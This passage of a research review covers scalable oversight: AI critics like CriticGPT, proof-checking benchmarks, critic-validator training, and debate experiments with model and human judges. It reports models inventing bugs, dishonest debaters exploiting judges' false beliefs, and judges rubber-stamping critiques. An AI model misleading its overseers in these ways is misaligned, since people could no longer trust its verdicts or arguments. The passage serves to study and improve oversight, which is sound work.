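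CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints far more often than people did. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off by generating 28 candidate critiques and choosing the one with the highest value of:

critique score + bonus × number of quoted passages

The critique score comes from a model trained on the programmers' rankings. A larger bonus favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance between the two errors would be best for training. Programmers who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

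Newer models still invent bugs when they debate. Elasky and colleagues found that critics sometimes traced correct code wrongly and then objected to an error that did not exist.

### Locating the first error

*FaithSieve* (2026) uses a task that directly tests whether a system can locate an error. The system reads a numbered mathematical proof and either accepts it or gives the number of the first wrong step. Binary accuracy measures whether the system accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, while exact accuracy also requires it to name the right step. Exact accuracy is a stricter measure of location, but it does not test the explanation. In the opening example, the judge who blames step 2 fails the exact test, but the judge who falsely claims that 64/27 equals 128/81 passes because it names the right step.

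Errors in either direction can have quite different causes. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) classified mistakes that models made when checking advanced proofs:

| | GPT-5.5 | Intern-S2-Preview-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proofs rejected | 95 | 17 |
| – because the model was too strict | 94 | 12 |
| Invalid proofs accepted | 112 | 251 |
| – with an unjustified logical leap | 51 | 100 |
| – with a calculation error | 15 | 32 |

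The smaller Intern model rarely rejected a valid proof, but it accepted more than twice as many invalid ones. Telling GPT-5.5 to be stricter might help it detect unjustified leaps, but would probably also make it reject more valid proofs.

Splitting a proof into steps involves the same trade-off. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a method on 200 competition proofs in which every step has a label. The method rewrites a proof as a set of modules, checks each one, and rejects the proof if any check in any of several runs finds an error. Small false-alarm rates add up under this rule. If a checker wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps and its mistakes are independent, it will reject about 45% of sound 30-step proofs in a single run (1 − 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.45). Repeating the check catches more real errors but also rejects more sound proofs.

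*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) compared whole-proof and step-by-step checking on 21 difficult proofs. A model checking whole proofs caught the errors in eight of the ten invalid ones. The errors it missed were false claims that were unfamiliar to the model and appeared in rigorous-looking arguments. The step-by-step system treats every step as unproven until it can fill in the reasoning, which makes such claims harder to overlook. But it failed to verify three valid proofs, and the test is too small to show which method is better overall.

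Arguments outside mathematics may not have numbered steps, but a checker can still go through a list of assumptions. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) planted 33 flaws in descriptions of how studies had measured a policy's effects. GPT-4o detected 73–76% of them and located 64–70%. In a separate comparison, asking about each type of assumption in turn caught 29 flaws, compared with 24 for a single request covering them all. The separate questions took eleven model calls instead of one, so some of the gain may have come from the extra computation.

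### Finding a flaw and accepting it anyway

Newer models can often explain a flaw but still give the wrong verdict. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) took experiments from published machine learning papers and introduced a methodological flaw into each, usually by changing about 2% of the text. Models had to choose the sounder design from each of 1,858 pairs, and earned credit only if they chose it in both orders. Claude Opus 5 did so for 77.9% of pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

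Ebadian and colleagues also tested whether models made correct choices for the right reasons. They took 8,781 cases in which a model had chosen correctly in only one of the two orders, since these seemed most likely to be lucky guesses. Another model compared the reasoning in each case with a description of the planted flaw. In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning identified the flaw and why it mattered. In 14.4%, it pointed to the right part of the design but gave a different reason, and in the remaining eight cases it missed the flaw entirely.

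Finding the flaw is easier here than in FindTheFlaws, because comparing two nearly identical texts shows where they differ. When the models chose wrongly, it was often because they misjudged the differences they had found. They dismissed the flaw as standard practice, accepted the justification given for it in the altered design, or took extra detail as a sign of rigour. Some called the same feature a flaw when the designs were shown in one order and a strength when the order was reversed. Two models were also told that one design was flawed and what type of flaw to look for, which substantially improved their results.

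A judge usually sees only one version of an argument. All the models were less accurate when they rated each design separately. Opus 5 gave the sounder design the higher rating in 68.8% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the remaining errors may be due to the test. Expert reviews suggest that about 86% of the pairs contain a real and important flaw, but the figure was only 66% among reviewed pairs that three leading models all missed.

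### One objection and an outside test

An untrusted critic can still be useful if something else tests its objections. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a generator writes an answer, a critic names one likely error in it, and a validator tests that point. The critic might pick a doubtful date in a biography for the validator to look up in Wikipedia, or propose an input likely to make a program fail.

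If the validator confirms the error, the critic receives a reward of 1 and the generator receives 0. If the answer passes the test, the generator receives 1 and the critic receives 0. The critic also receives 0 if its objection is invalid. Unlike a critic in debate, this critic gains nothing from a persuasive but false objection unless the validator makes a mistake.

The method avoids having to check everything. Let R(a, c) be 1 if answer a passes test c and 0 if it fails. A fully correct answer passes every test, so its overall score is its lowest result on any test. The critic looks for a test that the answer will fail, and the generator learns to leave it none:

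max over generators, min over critics: average of R(a, c)

With a perfect critic, one test would be as informative as testing everything, but real critics can miss errors, so a passed test does not prove that the answer is correct.

Wu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models to write short biographies and measured factual precision, the share of their claims that Wikipedia supported. These results are for the 8-billion-parameter model writing eight sentences:

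| Method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Precision | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Reward from a fixed model judge | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Critic chooses what to check | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

Letting the critic choose which facts to check gave slightly higher precision than checking every fact, with less than a fifth as many checks. The gains in programming were smaller. The average score across several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one starting model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another, beating the next-best method by less than one point both times. Training used about a tenth as many problems as that method, and 192,000 test cases compared with its 7.86 million.

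The critic has to keep learning along with the generator. In programming, when the critic was fixed, the share of its proposed tests that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted. In biographies, a smaller model reached slightly higher precision with a fixed critic than with a learning one (0.825 against 0.817), but partly by stating fewer facts. It averaged 17.8 correct facts with the fixed critic and 21.6 with the learning one.

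A reliable validator matters even more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its results with random ones, precision fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. The method therefore suits claims that a source or a program can settle. A judge is still needed when the dispute is over whether a treatment is appropriate or an assumption is reasonable.

### A claim-by-claim checking routine

These results suggest a routine for checking a long argument, whether the critic is a person or a model.

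1. **Split the text into claims.** Number each claim and list what it depends on, including unstated assumptions. Treat "these facts imply the conclusion" as a claim too. In *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026), hidden premises made up 44.4% of the problems that a proof checker reported, although nobody had confirmed that each report was right.
2. **Require evidence for every objection.** The critic should quote the disputed passage, explain the error and, where possible, give a counterexample or the correct value. CriticGPT attaches its comments to quoted code, and a prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) asks for a short quotation and explanation of the first error. "Step 3 seems unreliable" is a reason to look at step 3, but not to reject it.
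3. **Test the objection independently.** Give a checker the quoted claim and the relevant evidence without the critic's argument or preferred verdict. Use a calculation, a test run or the original source if one can settle the point. Otherwise the judge may simply repeat the critic's claim as if it had checked it.
4. **Decide how much the error matters.** Correct the claim and see whether the conclusion still holds. The models in *Tampered ML* often failed here, after they had already found the flaw.
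5. **Record what happened to every claim and objection.** Keep confirmed errors, rejected objections, unresolved points and failed checks separate. "No error found" does not mean that the argument is sound, especially if it is one whose error no one can locate.

A failed check is easy to mistake for a rejection. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* tested a system that either certifies an argument or declines to. In a run of 100 problems, 12 attempts crashed and 60 ended because the system could not produce a valid formal version of the argument. In 52 of those 60, no judge had assessed the argument. Counting those cases as rejections would have made the judge seem much stricter than it was.

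To find out how well the routine works, a developer can run it on a mixture of sound arguments and arguments with known errors. Suppose it produces these results on 50 of each:

| Result | Flawed arguments | Sound arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected for the real error | 30 | – |
| Rejected for a false reason | 12 | 10 |
| Accepted | 8 | 40 |

The routine's verdicts are 82% accurate, and it rejects 84% of the flawed arguments. But it finds the real error in only 60% of all the flawed arguments, and 22 of its 52 rejections are based on a false reason. Ten of those 22 are rejections of sound arguments, which a test containing only flawed arguments would miss.

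## Testing whether a debate improves a weaker model's verdicts

Finding a flaw helps an overseer only if it improves the judge's verdict. A developer can test this by comparing the judge's verdicts after a debate with its verdicts with less help, using answers already known to be right or wrong.

### Four conditions to compare

Elasky and colleagues compared four conditions that differ in what the judge reads.

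| Condition | What the judge reads |
|---|---|
| Answer alone | The question and the proposer's answer |
| Consultancy | The same, plus the proposer's defence of the answer |
| Single critique | The question, the answer, and the critic's verdict with its reasons |
| Full debate | The same as for a single critique, plus further speeches from both sides |

The conditions use the same questions and, where possible, the same answers, so that any difference in the verdicts comes from the added text. Comparing the single critique with the answer alone measures the effect of the critique, and comparing the full debate with the single critique measures the effect of the rebuttals. Researchers often report only the difference between debate and consultancy. That difference can be large either because debate improves the verdicts or because consultancy makes them worse, and telling which requires the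 answer-alone condition.

Asking the judge model to solve each problem itself is also useful, because its success rate indicates how hard the task is for it. This can't replace the answer-alone condition, since checking an answer is a different task from finding one. In most of the older experiments, the judge chose between two given answers, and "the judge alone" means a judge that chooses without reading any argument.

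### Hidden texts

The first clear gains from debate came from experiments in which the judge could not see the evidence. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people debate questions about science-fiction stories in front of human judges who had not read them. The debaters could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new evidence per round as people did, and often repeated itself.

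In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from model debaters on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one.

| Condition | Model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, without the story | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
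| Debate | 76% | 88% |
| Judge with the story | 92.5% | – |

For model judges, debate closed about 60% of the gap between judging without the story and judging with it. But a judge who has not read a story will benefit from any true information about it, even if the arguments are poor. Khan and colleagues checked this by removing parts of the debate. Judges did best with only the quotations, worse with quotations and arguments together, and worst with only the arguments. On balance, the arguments helped the debater defending the wrong answer.

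Hidden-text experiments therefore test mainly whether debaters can bring the right evidence to a judge. That ability would be useful, but it is different from helping a judge follow difficult reasoning. The experiments also depend on a tool that guarantees the quotations are real, which Kenton and colleagues (2024) thought may be unrealistic when people oversee far more capable systems. Such experiments should include a quotations-only condition, so that improvements due to the quotations aren't attributed to the arguments.

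### Forced false advocacy

In both experiments, the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. How much this lowers the baseline depends on how convincingly the consultant argues for wrong answers. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, human consultants defending a wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges were right 87% of the time, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer.

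Whether debate beats consultancy can depend on whether the consultant chooses its answer. Suppose a judge believes whatever the consultant says. If the experimenter assigns the answers, this judge is right 50% of the time. In the 2024 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, consultants allowed to choose picked the correct answer for 84% of questions on the tasks without a hidden text, so the same judge would be 84% accurate. A debate that left the judge 75% accurate would be 25 points better than the first baseline but nine points worse than the second.

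That accuracy would hide that the judge accepts every wrong answer, so results need to be split by whether the model chose correctly. Kenton and colleagues did this and found that judges were slightly less accurate in open debate than in open consultancy when the model had chosen the right answer, but much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. The second difference matters more for training, where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

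### Mixed results when nothing is hidden

The same 2024 study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Five of them, on maths, logic, science and general knowledge, had no hidden text. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides, and four models judged. On these five tasks, debate beat assigned consultancy but compared less favourably with the judge alone.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with the judge alone |
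|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Lower |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are the most informative judges here, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself. Debate gave GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro a small benefit or none.

To find out why judges failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong. In 11 of the 12 debates about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error of its own, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. In six of the 12 debates about common misconceptions, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose the reading that suited its answer.

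### How the capability gap affects success

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how well judges cope as debaters become more capable than they are. They tested 13 models as judges and as debaters, and measured each model's general capability by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. They then gave each model separate ratings for judging and for debating, using the formula from chess:

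probability of a correct verdict = 1 / (1 + 10^((D − J)/400))

Here J is the judge's rating and D is the debaters'. The judge is right 91% of the time when J is 400 points higher than D, and half the time when the two are equal.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but no better at convincing a judge of a wrong answer, presumably because a more capable model is also a better honest debater. Two of the other three question sets showed a similar pattern. On the fourth, neither the judging rating nor the deception rating changed much with capability.

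From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated a 51.7% chance of successful oversight when the debaters are 400 points more capable than the judge. This allows for intermediate models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, where that would help. The result is barely better than chance, since a judge that guesses at random in a debate is right 50% of the time, and the estimate falls towards 50% as the gap grows. The other three oversight games in the study had lower success rates, from 9% to 14%, but random players almost never win those games.

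The 400-point figure is an extrapolation, since the most and least capable models in the study were only 274 points apart. It comes from 20 questions per dataset, and the judge could not see the source article where there was one. The study compares different judges but doesn't compare each judge's verdicts with and without a debate, so it can't show whether debate helped any of them.

### Five pairings on code and logic

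Elasky and colleagues avoided both problems with earlier baselines. The judge saw everything the debaters saw, the proposer defended its own answer, and the critic could agree with it. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. A program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests, and a puzzle answer if it matched the target grid.

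The gains below are in points of macro-F1, where 0.01 is one point. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Debaters / judge | Task | Problems solved alone, debater / judge | Full debate minus consultancy | Single critique minus answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | +17.7 |
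| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | −1.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | +2.3 |

Debate helped three pairings and made no measurable difference to the other two, where the samples were large enough that a gain of more than about 3 to 5 points is unlikely. Extra computation does not seem to explain the gains, because when Elasky and colleagues gave the two Qwen judges a second consultant in place of a critic, one judge did not improve significantly and the other got worse.

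Most of the gain over consultancy came from rejecting more wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash accepted 22 wrong answers to the 120 puzzles after consultancy and 10 after debate. In all three successful pairings, the share of all answers that were wrongly accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share wrongly rejected changed by less than 3 points.

This result also depends on the baseline. On the puzzles, reading the proposer's defence helped judges recognise right answers but also led them to accept more wrong ones, which left more errors for the critic to correct. When Opus 4.5 saw only the answers, however, it rejected many right ones. With a critique added, the share of right answers it accepted rose by 33 percentage points, and it accepted slightly more of the wrong ones.

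One of the programming problems shows how a critique can help. The task is to build a tree with n nodes in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to s. The proposer's program reported that this was impossible only when s was less than n. Without a critique, the judge reran the examples from the problem and one trivial case, and accepted the program. The critic pointed out that the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1, which occurs when all the other nodes are children of the root. The judge derived this minimum itself and tried a new case with three nodes and a sum of 3. The smallest possible sum for three nodes is 5, so the program was wrong to treat this case as possible.

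### Rebuttals added cost but no accuracy

In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict after a single critique as after a full debate on 94% to 99% of problems, and neither version was measurably better. In the weakest pairing, the rebuttals changed more verdicts, turning 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but did not improve the judge's score.

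The older experiments also give little reason to add rounds. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three, and in the hidden-text debates of Khan and colleagues, GPT-3.5 became a markedly worse judge after the second round. In the three successful pairings, a single critique also cost between about a quarter and a half as much per problem as a full debate, not counting the cost of the original answer. A single critique is therefore the better choice for a one-off verdict, although rebuttals could still be useful in training.

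### When a critique helps

Elasky and colleagues attribute the split between the pairings to two conditions. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of repeating it. They measured the second condition by having Claude Opus read samples of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked anything itself, such as by tracing the program or testing a rule against the examples. The critics' scores below are calculated from the published counts of their verdicts.

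| Debaters / judge | Critic's macro-F1 | Judge's macro-F1, answer alone | Judge checked, answer alone | Judge checked, single critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | 78% | 100% |
| Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | 61% | 25% |

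In the first three pairings, the critic was clearly better than the judge, and the judge kept checking after reading a critique. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge or was worse, and the judge mostly stopped checking.

Whether a critic helps depends on how it compares with the judge. Every debater model was better at checking answers than at finding them, including those in the two unsuccessful pairings, so this advantage doesn't explain why only some pairings succeeded.

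On another programming problem, the gpt-oss judge gave its verdict with 99% confidence without checking what the program did. For an input of zero, the program printed 4 instead of the correct answer, 1. The critic named this input in its last speech, although it got the program's output wrong. The judge replied with a table in which a special rule for zero made the program print 1, but the program had no such rule.

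### How far to trust the two conditions

The experiment covered only five pairings, and in each one the two conditions either both held or both failed. It therefore cannot show whether one condition would be enough, or whether both reflect more capable models. Elasky and colleagues present the critic's advantage as a hypothesis that fits their data. The measurements of checking come from one model that labeled the transcripts, and no human reviewed its labels.

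The size of the gain depends on the judge and its instructions. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and to carry out its own check. A simpler prompt roughly halved the gain for the larger Qwen pairing, from 14.0 points to 7.3, because it raised the judge's score after consultancy from 0.69 to 0.77 and hardly changed its score after debate. Replacing the judge with the 122B model while keeping the original prompt reduced the gain to 3.3 points. With both changes, the gain was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

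Instructions to check can also backfire. In one debate, the proposer and critic both correctly said that a program worked, but the judge invented a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevented. Such cases led Elasky and colleagues to try the simpler prompt, but it made the gpt-oss judge worse, partly because that judge had relied on the longer prompt to format its verdicts properly.

The successful judges may also not have been checking as well as the table suggests. The percentages cover only correct verdicts, so they don't show what a judge does when the critic is wrong. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post about the same project, reports this for three pairings. The larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong, and the other two judges also did much worse when it was wrong. Critics tend to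 be wrong on harder problems, which explains part of the drop, and models from the same family may share blind spots. Even so, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of the benefit probably comes from the judge largely rubber-stamping the critic's superior judgement.

### What the maths results changed

The later post adds three pairings on competition maths, which brings the total to eight. Debate beat consultancy in five of them. The gpt-oss models, which had gained nothing on code, now counted among the successes, so whether debate helps can depend on the task as well as the models. These are the macro-F1 scores for maths:

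| Debaters / judge | Answer alone | Consultancy | Single critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

All three judges did worse with consultancy than with the answer alone. For gpt-oss, full debate beat consultancy by 6.4 points but did no better than the answer alone. Only the larger Qwen pairing improved on the answer-alone baseline. The maths results therefore add one clear success for critiques and a second case in which debate mainly avoided the harm that consultancy caused.

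A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 might unfairly favour debate, because judges agree with the proposer more often in consultancy and random guessing earns a higher macro-F1 when the guesses are split more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pairing on code. Judges that guessed at random, but accepted answers as often as the real judges did, would have a macro-F1 of 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. This gap accounts for about one point of the 14-point difference between the real judges' scores. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 percentage points.

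The same commenter argued that a critic who may agree with the proposer is not an adversary, so the experiments test a grader with extra help rather than debate as a safety method. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their format is not adversarial. Their results are good evidence about the value of an independent second opinion, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a critic is rewarded for winning.

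### An audit before use

Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's advantage on a small labelled sample of the intended task before relying on debate. The first step is to check the labels. They found problems in 57% of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular benchmark. One task asked for a series covering an inclusive range of dates. For 1 to 10 January that means ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. A critic that defends correct code on this task is scored as wrong, and so is a judge that agrees.

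Suppose a developer has 200 reliably labeled answers, of which 140 are right and 60 are wrong. The developer records the judge's verdicts when it sees only the answer, the critic's verdicts, and the judge's verdicts after it reads the critique.

| | Judge, answer alone | Critic | Judge after the critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 126 | 133 | 131 |
| Right answers rejected | 14 | 7 | 9 |
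| Wrong answers accepted | 36 | 15 | 18 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 24 | 45 | 42 |
| Accuracy | 75% | 89% | 86.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The critic is much better than the unaided judge, mainly because it accepts fewer wrong answers, so the first condition holds. The judge's own verdicts improve by 17 points of macro-F1. The developer counts the verdicts that changed to check whether this improvement could be due to chance. If the critique corrected 31 verdicts and made 8 correct ones wrong, the judge gained 23 correct verdicts out of 200, and the 95% interval for the gain in accuracy runs from about 6 to 17 percentage points. With a smaller sample, the developer could easily miss a real benefit.

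The totals cannot show whether the judge is checking. A judge that simply copied the critic would have a macro-F1 of 0.86, higher than this one. The developer should therefore split the judge's verdicts by whether the critic was right:

| | Cases | Judge correct | A judge that copies the critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic right | 178 | 165 (93%) | 178 (100%) |
| Critic wrong | 22 | 8 (36%) | 0 (0%) |

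This judge overrules some bad critiques but accepts most of them. Copying the critic does little harm as long as the critic is honest and usually right, but it also lets a misleading critic decide the verdict. Because 22 cases give only a rough estimate of how often the judge accepts bad critiques, the developer could add some deliberately false ones to improve the estimate.

The next step is to read a sample of the judge's explanations, including some from wrong verdicts. Good signs are a calculation that isn't in the debate, a new test case, or a rule tried against an example the proposer did not mention. Bad signs include restating the critic's point as though it were a finding, or testing only the examples the debaters supplied. When judges accepted a wrong answer on the ARC puzzles, it was nearly always because they had adopted the proposer's rule without testing it properly.

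If the critic is no better than the judge alone, more speeches are unlikely to help, and the developer should find a better critic or leave the critique out. If the critic is better but the judge's verdicts don't improve, the developer should change the judge or its prompt and repeat the test. If the verdicts improve and the judge can overrule a bad critique, a single critique is the sensible default, with rebuttals added only where they improve the results on the sample. A pass applies only to the task, models and prompts tested. On code, the same gpt-oss pairing gained nothing from debate, and on maths it would have passed or failed depending on whether the developer compared debate with consultancy or with the answer alone.

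## People and panels as judges

A developer whose model judge accepts too many bad critiques could use a person instead, or several judges. In Khan and colleagues' debates about a text hidden from the judge, people judged better than models. Khan and colleagues traced most of the people's wrong verdicts to mistakes by the honest debater, such as badly chosen quotations.

Judges who have never read a story have little reason to favour either answer. On most other subjects, they already have beliefs that a debater can exploit. Irving and colleagues worried about a debater who opens with a false statement the judge already believes, because the reply may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge does not. Even in Michael and colleagues' debates about stories, 24% to 29% of wrong verdicts involved a dishonest debater appealing to the judge's false intuition.

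### Can debate correct a false belief?

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured what judges believed before and after a debate. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about and wrote ten pairs of true and false claims about each.

A participant first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The participant then chose between two specific claims, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Next, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the specific claims for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and the participant answered again.

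The study covers 507 human decisions in five conditions. In the main comparison, one group read a debate and another questioned a consultant.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |
| Average confidence before (0–100) | 58 | 57 |
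| Average confidence after | 68 | 73 |

Debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of people, but consultancy also misled more than a fifth of them while making them more confident. These consultants were assigned an answer to argue for. Open consultants, who choose their answer, would probably have misled fewer people.

The gain from debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028). However, the debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, which left it more room to improve than the consultancy group had. Chance could explain the gap between the final scores of 57.6% and 48.8%, since a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −6 to 24 percentage points.

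Most of the improvement came from people who started with a false general belief. Accuracy rose from 20% to 44% in this group and from 62% to 70% among people who started with a true general belief. Neither change is significant on its own, and the first group was still wrong more often than right. After the debate, another 89 people answered a question about a different claim on the same topic. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, too little to establish that a corrected belief carries over to related questions.

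Judges' confidence after a debate helped show which verdicts to trust. In the pooled debate data, about 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those that judges gave with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 left only 28% of the verdicts and hardly improved accuracy. The same filter could do harm after consultancy, which made judges more confident without making them more accurate.

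Rahman, Issaka and colleagues studied prior beliefs in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using claims about COVID-19 and climate change. According to Carro and colleagues, the study divided judges into mainstream and sceptical groups by their beliefs, and found debate more helpful than consultancy. People in that study started with higher accuracy and gained less. Model judges with human-like personas did better than both people and models without personas.

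### The same debates before model judges

Carro and colleagues also tested eight models as judges. These are the results for six of them when they answered without any instructions about what to believe:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4%* |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
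| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5%* |

The stars mark significant changes. The remaining two judges, small Llama and Qwen models, also lost some accuracy.

Debate improved people's verdicts more reliably than the models', but all the models in the table except Gemma were right far more often than people, before and after the debate. Much of those models' accuracy probably came from answering the question themselves, using facts learned in training. Debate could add little to that, whereas most of the people were close to guessing and had more room to improve. The comparison therefore measures how much debate changes a judge's mind. It gives no reason to prefer a person to GPT-5.2 as a judge of these claims, and it doesn't show which would do better on a question that is new to both.

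To remove the models' head start, Carro and colleagues told them to hold either the true or the false general belief, which lowered their average accuracy to about 50%. Debate then moved Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 50% to 60% overall, and from 4% to 20% with a false belief.

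Instructing a model to hold a belief is a poor substitute for using a person who actually holds it. The models were instructed to answer from a given perspective but to revise it if the debate supplied strong reasons, so a model that refused to change its answer may only have been staying in character. The models' assigned beliefs were also stronger than people's real ones. Before the debate, models gave the specific answer that fitted their general belief 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

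The study has other limits. The larger commercial judges may not have been much weaker than the debaters, and no domain experts reviewed the claims. One of the general statements labeled true, that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, is debatable.

### Checking an answer that is probably right

Overseers often know a model's answer before they check it, and they expect it to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects overseers' judgement. They asked 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a model from 2023, and knew that its answers were usually but not always correct. They spent about 20 minutes per question checking the answer online. Half also received a list of research questions that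 GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. The freelancers were right on 74% without the list and 73% with it, so accepting every answer would have been at least as accurate as doing the research. Their confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after the research even when the answer was wrong, though less than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. The list was little help in finding contradictions. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of its suggested research questions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

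Showing people an argument for each answer did not clearly solve the problem. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, the model alone was right 75% of the time, people who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, and people who also read one argument for each answer were right 73% of the time. Nobody in either experiment judged a multi-round debate, so the results are more relevant to how people check answers than to debate itself.

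A person working with a model can also appear to supervise it well without supervising it at all. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of some four-choice questions and guesses the rest, for a total of 55%. A model gets 60% right, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the others, the pair will score 76% (40% plus 60% of the remaining 60%). The pair scores higher than either would alone, even though the person hasn't caught any of the model's errors by examining its arguments.

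Recchia and colleagues found signs of this strategy in a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On the general-knowledge questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not, and they did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern gives little support to the idea that people succeeded by cross-examining the model. A test of human judges should therefore include the score a judge would get by accepting every answer.

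### Sounding more convincing

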